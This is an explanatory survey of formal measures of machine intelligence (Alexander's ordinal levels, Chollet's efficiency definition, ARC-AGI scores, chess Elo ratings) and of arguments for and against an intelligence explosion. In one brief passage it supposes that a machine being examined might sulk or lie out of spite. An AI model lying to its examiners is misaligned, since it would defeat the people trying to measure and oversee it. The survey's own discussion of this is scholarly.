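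An agent knows that certain codes are codes of ordinals, and its level is the smallest ordinal greater than all of those ordinals. An agent that recognised the codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but never realised that the loop in the table is also a code, would have level ω. An agent that also recognised the loop, and the loop with any number of print commands added, but nothing further, would have level ω·2.

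Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares the measure to a ladder. A ladder with a top rung is a poor test, because it can't distinguish climbers who all reach the top. Alexander's ladder has no top, and every agent has a rung it cannot reach. He does not claim the measure is the one true measure of intelligence, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

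Alexander's measure is narrow even as a measure of mathematical knowledge. It resembles the way logicians measure the strength of systems of axioms. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, notes that a common version of the logicians' measure does not change when one adds true statements of a certain kind as axioms. These include all true statements of ordinary arithmetic, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. By such a standard, a machine could learn the answers to all the famous problems in number theory without becoming more intelligent.

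A machine can also reach a higher level without creativity. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts a large ordinal because it trusts its mathematics professor, who vouched for the ordinal.

The measure would be hard to apply to a real machine. Alexander proposes ordering the machine to state every fact it knows in a certain formal language, then cutting off its senses. He admits that some machines might sulk or lie out of spite. Even if the machine cooperated, the examiner would have to wait forever for the full list, and no general procedure can decide which programs on it are codes.

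### Why an agent ranks above one it knows and trusts

Alexander says that agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, meaning that everything B believes is true. He proves that A then has a higher level than B, provided that A knows a basic fact about ordinals: a program that prints only codes is itself a code.

1. A knows B's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly those programs that B would ever recognise as codes.
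2. A knows that B is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints really is a code.
3. A can therefore conclude that P is a code too.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those B recognises, which is B's level by definition.
5. A's level is greater than every ordinal whose code it recognises, including P's, so it is greater than B's level.

If B has level ω, for example, P prints codes for all the finite ordinals and stands for ω, so A's level must be at least ω + 1. A can work this out without running B, just by putting B's code into a larger program and reasoning about the result.

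It follows that no agent can totally endorse itself, since its level would then be higher than itself. The philosopher William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that a machine of this kind cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Löb's theorem, from 1955, sets a related limit on proof systems. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement.

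It also follows that there is no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would decrease forever. Even a reader who rejects the measure has to accept this, because it does not mention intelligence. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves a similar theorem about systems of axioms. Among systems that are above a certain minimum strength and are all right about a broad class of statements, there is no infinite chain in which each proves that the next is right about that class.

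These results require a strong form of endorsement. Walsh notes that infinite chains exist if each system only has to prove the next free of contradictions. This doesn't help an intelligence explosion much, because each system is still weaker than the one before, in the sense that it cannot prove its predecessor free of contradictions.

### The inference against an intelligence explosion

Alexander applies the theorem to a machine S₁ that designs a machine S₂. S₁ presumably knows the code it writes. If S₁ wants S₂ to be highly intelligent, it should design S₂ not to believe mathematical falsehoods. S₁ then knows S₂'s code and knows that S₂ is truthful, so by the theorem S₁ has the higher intelligence level. On these assumptions, no machine can design a more intelligent one, and a series of machines that each design the next must end. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is "not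 a foregone conclusion" even if machines become very advanced.

The claim that the series must end does little to weaken Chalmers's argument, which needs only about a hundred generations. A series that starts at level ω can have any finite number of members. The claim that each machine has a lower level than its designer does threaten his argument.

Alexander says that later machines might still be faster and better at solving problems while their knowledge declined. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow each time the player cuts off a head, but always dies if the player keeps cutting. This will not much reassure someone who fears an intelligence explosion, because faster machines that solve more problems are what they fear.

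The measure doesn't capture these gains because its agents have unlimited time. Two theorem provers that can eventually prove the same theorems have the same level, even if one needs a second for a proof that takes the other a billion years. Most progress in AI consists of finding answers with less time and data, which would not raise an agent's level.

A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs from fixed axioms. By the theorem, anyone who has read such a program's code and knows that its axioms are true can write down an ordinal greater than any the program would ever recognise. This person ranks above the program on Alexander's measure, but may still be unable to find most of the proofs it finds.

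Another weakness is the assumption that designers know their designs are truthful. The builders of a neural network have its code and all its learned parameters, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't know that the network believes only truths. They usually have evidence that it believes some falsehoods.

Alexander's argument also does not apply to the self-improving programs that researchers have built so far. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and develop the versions that do well on programming tests, but high scores do not prove that a version is truthful. Wang and colleagues also find that an agent's score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement.

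Designers could adopt stricter methods. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply proofs with their modifications. This is closer to what Alexander assumes, but a proof that a change preserves a particular property of a system establishes much less than a proof that everything the system will ever believe is true.

Alexander considers the objection that S₂ might learn from the world after S₁ has built it. He replies that S₂ will have made only finitely many observations by any given time, and that we could tell S₁ what they were. But telling S₁ changes the comparison, because if S₂ has learned of a larger ordinal from a trusted teacher, passing on the lesson raises S₁'s level too. S₂ may still be well above S₁ as it was when it built S₂.

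### A successor that outranks its designer

Even within Alexander's framework, a machine can build a successor with a higher level than its own if it doesn't have to know that the successor is truthful. Suppose S₁ is truthful and knows its own code. It writes a program P that prints every program S₁ would recognise as a code. It then gives its successor, S₂, all its own knowledge and the extra axiom that P is a code.

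Because S₁ is truthful, P prints only codes, so the axiom is true and S₂ is truthful too. P stands for S₁'s level, and S₂ recognises P, so S₂ has a higher level than S₁. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because S₁ cannot know that it is truthful and so doesn't know that the axiom is true. S₂ can build S₃ in the same way, and the levels can keep rising forever.

The construction is a variant of an idea Alan Turing used. Walsh describes how Turing extended systems of axioms by adding the statement that the system is consistent, then adding the same statement about the extended system, and so on. A system cannot prove its own consistency, but anyone who accepts its axioms has good reason to accept that it is consistent.

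Alexander's theorem therefore limits what designers can know about their designs, but they can still build designs that outrank them. The construction also counts against his measure, because S₂ reaches a higher level by a step that requires no new idea.

Other researchers treat the same limit as a problem of trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that builds a successor much more intelligent than itself, and asks how to make sure the successor will serve the original agent's goals. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to rewrite its own code cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify that its successor is generally intelligent, though it may see the successor do better on tests. These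 limits make an intelligence explosion less likely only if machines or their owners refuse to build successors they cannot verify.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) discusses a different formal limit, under which a machine that only revises itself internally stays within the same class of computational power. It concludes that recursive self-improvement doesn't imply unbounded self-improvement. This limit does little to settle the dispute about an explosion either, because, as Chalmers told Bringsjord, such classes are too broad to distinguish a mouse from Einstein.

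### Designers who keep secrets

Alexander recognised one exception from the start. Suppose two machines, S and T, design a third, U, together, and each writes part of the code and keeps it secret from the other. Neither knows all of U's code, so neither totally endorses U, and U may have a higher level than both. S and T can still both trust U if they trust each other.

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander develops this into a parallel with biology. Charles Darwin held that no organism can fertilise itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another individual. Alexander derives a similar law for truthful machines. If each machine knows that the next is truthful, and a lone designer always knows the code of its design, then an endless line of descent must include machines with more than one designer.

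The law still holds when a designer uses random numbers. If a lone designer knows that its design is one of several possible machines, and that the design is truthful whichever one it is, it must know that all of them are truthful, so it ranks above each of them. If S and T have a common ancestor that designed both and could work out U's code and truthfulness from theirs, then U ranks below that ancestor.

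Alexander speculates that people who want capable machines should create a wide variety of them, so that the machines can collaborate, and that people who fear losing control might create only one. Creating only one would be a weak safeguard, since the construction with the extra axiom needs only one designer.

Strangely, secrecy makes a better machine possible, but only by keeping T's level down. If S later showed T its part of the code, U would not change, but T would then know both U's code and its truthfulness, and would rank above U. S and T would also rank above U as a pair if they pooled what they knew.

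### Environments as voters

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, another paper from the same year, Alexander (2019) returns to agents that act and earn rewards. He compares two agents by a vote among environments instead of giving each agent a score. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

Simple majority voting among environments can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C in one environment, B, C, A in a second, and C, A, B in a third. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the theory of elections, rules out a large class of remedies. It covers voting methods that respect unanimous preferences and decide between two candidates only by how voters rank those two. With three or more candidates and finitely many voters, the only such method that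 always gives a consistent ranking lets one voter decide everything.

With infinitely many voters there are other methods, as Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972. Each is based on a free ultrafilter, which is a list of winning coalitions that follows these rules:

- Of any coalition and its opposition, exactly one wins.
- Adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose.
- The members that two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition.
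- No single voter wins alone.

These rules prevent circular rankings. If A beats B in one winning coalition of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two coalitions share, and those shared environments also form a winning coalition. The rules also imply that no finite coalition wins. If one did, it could be split repeatedly into smaller winning coalitions until a single environment won alone, which the rules forbid. An agent's results in any finite number of environments therefore make no difference to its rank. Under the Legg–Hutter measure, by contrast, a finite number of environments determines almost all of an agent's score.

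The method ranks any two deterministic agents without using program lengths. It also ignores the size of rewards, so multiplying all the rewards in one environment by 10,000 doesn't change the ranking. This makes it possible to prove general results about teams. One kind of team is an agent that behaves like its first member if the first observation is an even number and like its second member if it is odd. Alexander proves that if A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′.

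Average reward doesn't have this property. Suppose that even and odd environments have equal weight.

| Agent | Reward in even environments | Reward in odd environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B are better on average than A′ and B′, but they form a worse team because each plays in the environments where it is weak. An election avoids this result only because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning coalition, leaving the others with no influence. If the even environments win, A ranks below A′, so the theorem doesn't apply.

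This is a drawback when a team is well chosen. A team that used B in even environments and A in odd ones would earn 1 everywhere, but the election would rank it level with either A or B. Alexander proves that every team of this kind ranks level with one of its members, so none ranks above both.

A larger drawback is that mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can write down a concrete example. If one agent does better in all but finitely many of the listed environments, it ranks higher under every free ultrafilter. But if each of two agents does better in infinitely many environments, some free ultrafilters rank the first higher and others the second. The ranking then depends on an arbitrary choice, as it does with the reference machine, but here nobody can state what the choice was.

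The election also only ranks the agents. An agent gains one vote in an environment whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival or 0.00001 more, so we can't tell how far one machine is ahead of another or whether progress is accelerating. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander notes that he had unknowingly reinvented a standard construction of the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. These numbers lack the Archimedean property and could be used to preserve the sizes of the rewards, but the construction still requires a free ultrafilter.

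One of Alexander's arguments for the election was that it allows such theorems. He doubted that anyone would prove interesting ones about the Legg–Hutter measure, whose definition depends on so many specific choices. But the theorem on mixtures of agents that he and his colleagues proved in 2023 applies to that measure and doesn't require an ultrafilter.

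## Definitions of intelligence as efficiency

Alexander's idealised agents have unlimited time, and the Legg–Hutter measure does not account for how much computing an agent needs to earn its rewards. Other writers define intelligence as what an agent achieves relative to the resources it uses, much as fuel economy is distance relative to petrol. Under this definition, a machine can become more intelligent by achieving the same results with fewer resources.

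### Power divided by resources

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) defines intelligence as an agent's power to reach its goals divided by the resources it uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed the same ratio in 2008. He suggested measuring the power by ranking all possible outcomes according to the agent's preferences and finding the fraction at least as good as the one it brought about. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit, so if one outcome in a thousand is at least that good, the agent's power is about 10 bits.

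| Agent | Power in bits | Hours of computing | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| C | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

A and B achieve the same outcome, so a measure of achievement ranks them equally. If we divide achievement by computing time, A is a hundred times as intelligent as B, and C ranks last even though its outcome is in the best millionth, far better than A's or B's.

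Real systems differ in the same way. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of a 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, solved 24 per cent of them at 20 cents per puzzle. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without neural networks that solved 13 per cent of a different set of the puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. That is about 3,000 times as many solutions per dollar, but the low cost does not help with the puzzles the program cannot solve. Dividing by resources favours agents that use few resources, even if they can do little, so the ratio is easiest to interpret when two agents achieve the same thing.

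The ranking also depends on which resource we count. If we count elapsed time, a machine on hardware twice as fast is twice as intelligent, and a speed explosion is automatically an intelligence explosion. If we count computing steps, faster hardware makes no difference. Efficiency can also keep rising after performance has reached its maximum. A perfect tic-tac-toe program can't play any better, but engineers can raise its ratio of performance to energy by running it on less energy, until they reach a physical limit.

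An explosion depends less on this average than on how much an extra unit of resources adds. Yudkowsky later described three possibilities. In the "fizzle", a machine that invests an amount of thinking w in improving itself gains only log(w). If w is a million, the gain is about 13.8, and reinvesting it raises the next return by roughly 0.00001, so growth stalls almost immediately. In the "combustion", machines speed up economic growth gradually, because no single machine contributes much compared with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky supports the third possibility, an explosion, with human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison heavily oversimplified. It also assumes that the two gains in intelligence were about the same size, which requires a scale for measuring both.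 Recent growth models use computational efficiency in place of intelligence, which, as Ord notes, avoids the need to measure intelligence.

### Chollet's definition

The best-known definition measures efficiency by the information used rather than by computing time. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence because its developers can increase that skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. For example, OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

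Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires skill. In the formal version, the learner practises a task and then produces a program, which takes the test without further help. Skill belongs to the program and intelligence to the learner. For each task, Chollet takes the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill, and expresses three other quantities as fractions of its length:

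- Priors are the part of this solution that the learner's initial state already supplies. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives during practice. If a slow learner has to see the same thing many times before absorbing it, the repetitions count as well.
- Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that is still missing when one has both the learner's initial state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

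The simplest rule that fits past cases can fail on new ones, as one of Chollet's examples shows. A learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both, but it fails on the test, where −0.1 is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test right.

The contribution of each task to the learner's intelligence is

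value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the possible courses of practice, where those that fail to produce the required skill contribute nothing. The learner's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen scope, meaning the set of tasks that count and the value of each.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and two learners start with the same 200 bits of relevant knowledge. One needs 300 bits of experience to reach the required skill, and the other, which learns less from what it sees, needs 800. If the generalization difficulty is the same for both, the denominators are 0.5 and 1, so the first learner is twice as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled. "Twice" has a clear meaning here, because the first learner needed half as much information. The formula sets no maximum, since the denominator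 can be arbitrarily small, but a learner with almost no relevant information can only guess.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. It also leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk, which Chollet says others could add. So a machine that learned chess from ten games but needed a power station to do it would score higher than an equally knowledgeable machine that needed a thousand games but only a small battery. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our broad notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

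Suppose each machine in a self-improving series passes everything it has learned to its successor. Each successor can do more, but because this definition counts inherited knowledge as priors, its intelligence need not rise. Only a better way of learning would raise it. A machine could therefore surpass every human expert and still be less intelligent than a child. Someone who fears losing control of such a machine would have reason to care more about what it can do than about its intelligence in this sense.

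### Why the scope is human

Legg and Hutter's measure includes every computable environment. Chollet thinks a measure needs a narrower scope, and that human tasks are the only scope people can currently assess. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who do well at one sport tend to do well at others, so a researcher could extract a general factor of fitness from the results. But that factor would not show that human bodies can cope with every environment, and they could not survive on Venus, for example.

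Human minds seem to be specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People are also good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and nearly helpless in four. Tests of general intelligence don't reveal these limits, because their designers leave out tasks that people can't do.

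Chollet also thinks that the value of a task is subjective. He says we would not recognise a system as intelligent if what it could learn had nothing in common with what we can learn. This is a reason for humans to start with human tasks, but it doesn't show that other tasks are unimportant. A machine that is good at four-dimensional geometry may use that skill to design something that matters to people.

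### Learners with a wider range than ours

Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit. He says that people may build systems that generalise better than humans do, or that can learn a wider range of tasks, and that either kind would have more than human intelligence. However, his rules for a fair comparison require all the systems to have the same scope, be able to reach the same level of skill, and start with similar knowledge. These rules work well for a machine that learns the same things as people but faster, and less well for one that learns things people cannot.

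Suppose two machines learn every human task equally efficiently, and each task contributes 1. The second machine can also learn an equal number of tasks that neither people nor the first machine can learn, and each of these contributes 0.5.

| Scope | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Human tasks and the additional ones | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Whatever each machine can learn | 1 | 0.75 |

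The second machine's advantage does not show up when both machines are scored on the human scope, and it counts against that machine when each is scored on its own scope. Only the combined scope gives the expected ranking. To use it, people would have to assign values to tasks they cannot learn and decide what counts as doing those tasks well.

Fixing the level of skill also hides some differences. If two machines reach the level of a human chess expert after 50 games, they rank equally, even if one then stops improving and the other goes on to beat everyone. Chollet's formula has a variant that uses the highest skill each system can reach, but he says it isn't meaningful to compare the efficiency of systems whose skills end up far apart. His definition could still support one strong claim about superintelligence, that a machine can learn anything people can learn with a hundredth of the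 practice.

### Chollet's case against an explosion, and Yudkowsky's reply

Two years before he published the definition, Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a person's intelligence depends on their body, environment and culture as well as their brain, so a machine could not become arbitrarily intelligent by improving its own brain. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

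Chollet first denies that there is any general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He says humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Yudkowsky replies that the average includes worlds without regularities, and that ours has many. He compares several ways of predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so it can learn any fixed bias from a few hundred tosses. A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of one third for heads. Each predictor does well in more of the worlds we might plausibly live in than the one before. Yudkowsky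 seems to me clearly right, and Chollet accepts in his 2019 paper that the theorem's average does not describe the problems in our universe.

Chollet's argument about bodies is also weak. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands and a movable head. Yudkowsky points out that people learn to fly aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them for, and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. A three-day delay while a machine adapted to a new body would hardly prevent an intelligence explosion. Chollet shows that some experience is necessary, but he would have to show that a lot is necessary.

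Culture is a harder case, because children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that human brains evolved with other people present, so there was no selection pressure to manage without them, and engineers might still build minds that can. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which played Go against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly, and the winner is always clear. On Chollet's later definition, a system can gain skill through that much practice without being very intelligent. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture where practice is fast and results are clear, but it is weaker evidence about fields like medicine, where a trial may take years.

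Chollet also argues from exceptional people. If brains were decisive, he says, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are little evidence of what other designs could do. The cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. Events have since favoured Yudkowsky. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that Levent Alpöge produced with the AI model Claude. Such models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so Chollet was right that culture supplies much of their ability, but they still solved problems that the best human minds had failed to solve.

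Chollet also says that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to build a better one, just as no single person can. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Chollet's evidence shows that humans owe much of their power to techne. But a machine could acquire much of the same techne by reading and by using our tools, so the evidence doesn't show that it would need a civilisation of its own. Yudkowsky adds that large groups often combine their abilities badly. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online.

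Their last disagreement is about growth. Chollet observes that self-improving systems are common, from investments to science, and says that bottlenecks keep their progress roughly linear. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster and guesses that progress might speed up only 50 times, which would still be a lot. He broadly agrees that science has not accelerated recently, but blames its institutions. The two are partly arguing about different quantities, neither of which measures intelligence. Unlike economic output, scientific progress has no unit, so whether physics advanced as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years depends on how one weighs its discoveries.

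### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. Nearly every puzzle has its own rule, so practising on other puzzles should help little. The score is the proportion of puzzles solved. It can serve as a proxy for efficiency only when the solvers being compared have similar prior knowledge and experience.

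Today's solvers do not meet that condition. In December 2026, Faisal reported that the best entry in the annual contest solved 91 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, compared with 24 per cent for the 2025 winner. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87 per cent without internet access, but it uses a language model with 176 billion parameters, which brings far more knowledge to the test than the puzzles assume. A model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch reached only 36 per cent. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde argues that even the first version is still a good test of learning from little data if one excludes large language models and artificial training puzzles.

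ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures a kind of efficiency directly. It consists of games without instructions, and it scores a machine by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number taken by first-time human players. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified model scored 0.5 per cent at the launch and 7.8 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software that let it keep notes, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent with the software that preserved its reasoning, while the best score with the standard software was 81.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2. The scores therefore measure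 the efficiency of a model together with its software.

A full score means that the machine completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A machine that needed half as many actions would get the same score, so the score can't show how far a machine exceeds the human level. The action counts are more informative, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence of superhuman efficiency in the use of actions, but weaker evidence of superhuman intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the model had already read far more than any person has when it started to play.

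Action counts also have a limit. If a person finishes a level in 40 actions and the shortest solution takes 20, no machine can be more than twice as efficient as that person on that level, however intelligent it is. Costs can keep falling after action counts reach their minimum, so a nearly saturated test can still distinguish systems by cost. Two settings of GPT-6 Astra both scored 98.4 per cent, one for $18,147 and the other for $19,285. But if later systems bring the cost down to a few dollars, that will show how cheaply they can play these games, not whether they can solve any problem that people can't.

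## Chess ratings above the human range

In chess, the opponent sets the problems, so the test gets harder as the players improve, whereas people fixed the levels of ARC-AGI-3 in advance. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a spectator can record the result without understanding the moves. Chess players have therefore extended a rating scale designed for humans to programs that no human can beat.

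### The rating formula

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system, and FIDE, the international chess federation, introduced it in 1971. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each expect half a point per game. If A is rated 400 points higher than B, the exponent is −1 and E is 10/11, so A is expected to score ten points for every one that B scores. With a rating lead of 800, E is 100/101 and the ratio is 100 to 1. These ratios include the half points from draws.

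The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the formula's predictions are right, Elo ratings form an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

### The best engines and the best humans

According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen leads the human players in December 2026 with 2,804, 12 points ahead of both Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, or "engines", rated Stockfish 17.1 highest at blitz in May, at 3,792. Its blitz list draws on almost two million games between 2,782 programs.

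Stockfish's CCRL rating is 988 points higher than Carlsen's FIDE rating, which would mean odds of about 295 to 1 in Stockfish's favor if both ratings were on the same scale. But FIDE's ratings come from games between people and CCRL's from games between programs, so the difference has a clear meaning only if other games connect the two pools.

Matches between top humans and today's engines would not measure the rating gap between them well. Suppose a grandmaster loses all 100 games of a match. If the grandmaster could realistically draw a game but not win one, this result would occur about 14 per cent of the time with a gap of 800 points and 82 per cent of the time with a gap of 1,200. Larger gaps make the result even more likely, so the best-fitting estimate of the gap is infinite.

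Testers can use a chain of opponents to rate engines that are too strong for people to beat. Engines that sometimes lost to people also played stronger engines, which played stronger ones still. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tracked the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and games between engines after that. They put the best engine of July 2021 at 3,547, which is 665 points above Carlsen's peak of 2,882, and compared a top human player's chances against it to a top amateur's against a grandmaster.

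A chain of comparisons between players works only if odds multiply. If A takes ten points from B for every one it gives up, and B does the same to C, then A should beat C by 100 to 1. Nothing in the rules of chess guarantees this, since C's style might trouble A. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists an engine that scored 9.3 per cent against opponents rated 392 points higher on average, where the rating formula predicts 9.5 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence that odds multiply, because the testers calculate an engine's rating from its results, so the two figures should nearly agree anyway. A proper test would use ratings from one set of games to predict the results of another.

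Banks also gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, both for chess with rearranged starting positions. The difference doesn't show that Stockfish is better at one variant, because each list has its own opponents and its own arbitrary zero. The size of a point also varies, probably because rating programs treat draws differently. On the second list, Stockfish 18 scored 63.4 per cent against opponents rated an average of 72 points lower, but that score corresponds to a 95-point difference in the standard formula.

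The need for a chain would matter in an intelligence explosion. If one engine were suddenly 2,000 points ahead of every other, it would win almost every game, and testers couldn't distinguish it from an engine 3,000 points ahead. They might be able to fill the gap with weakened versions of the new engine, such as copies given less time per move.

### Linear and exponential progress in the same games

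Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength s in the Bradley–Terry model. The odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths, so player A's expected score against player B is s_A/(s_A + s_B). Setting s = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, turns this into Elo's formula, so adding 400 points to a rating multiplies the player's strength by ten. The 10 and 400 are conventions, chosen to match an earlier rating system.

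Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year. The table shows a steady gain of that size on three scales.

| Years | Rating gained | Strength (start = 1) | Expected score against the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 376 | 8.7 | 89.7% |
| 20 | 752 | 76 | 98.7% |
| 30 | 1,128 | 661 | 99.8% |

The rating grows linearly and the strength exponentially, but the expected score has almost stopped rising after 20 years. Ratings are useful for choosing an evenly matched opponent, and odds are useful for betting on games. The Legg–Hutter measure would use the expected score, because it is based on average reward in a fixed environment. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is best described as linear or exponential.

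The choice between rating and strength does not affect whether there is a singularity. Ord shows that if a quantity passes every finite value by some date, its logarithm does so by the same date. Suppose a program's strength after t years were 10/(10 − t). It would reach 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 after 9.99 years. Its rating would reach 400, 800 and 1,200 at the same times, and both would become infinite after 10 years. A steady gain of 37.6 points a year produces no singularity on either scale.

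Claims about faster-than-exponential growth are less secure because they depend on the scale. If strength grows as 10^(t²), it eventually overtakes every exponential, but the corresponding rating, 400t², grows only quadratically. A researcher who reports faster-than-exponential progress therefore has to specify the scale.

### Computing power and Thorstad's argument

Chess programs choose moves by looking ahead, and the computing power this takes grows quickly with depth. In a simplified example from Thompson and colleagues, each player has ten possible moves per turn. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. If each extra move of depth takes ten times as much computing power and adds about the same number of rating points, the rating will rise with the logarithm of computing power.

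The historical data fit this pattern. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings. The team behind Deep Blue, which later beat Kasparov, had estimated 200 points for chess.

But software also improved over the same decades, so some of the 242 points may be due to better programming. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with far more computing power.

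Thorstad uses these results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Thompson and colleagues also studied weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and in all five fields performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Thorstad infers that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, so exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. Critics might object that chess ratings and the other metrics are poor measures of intelligence. Thorstad invites them to supply plausible metrics that consistently show exponential growth, and says nobody has done so.

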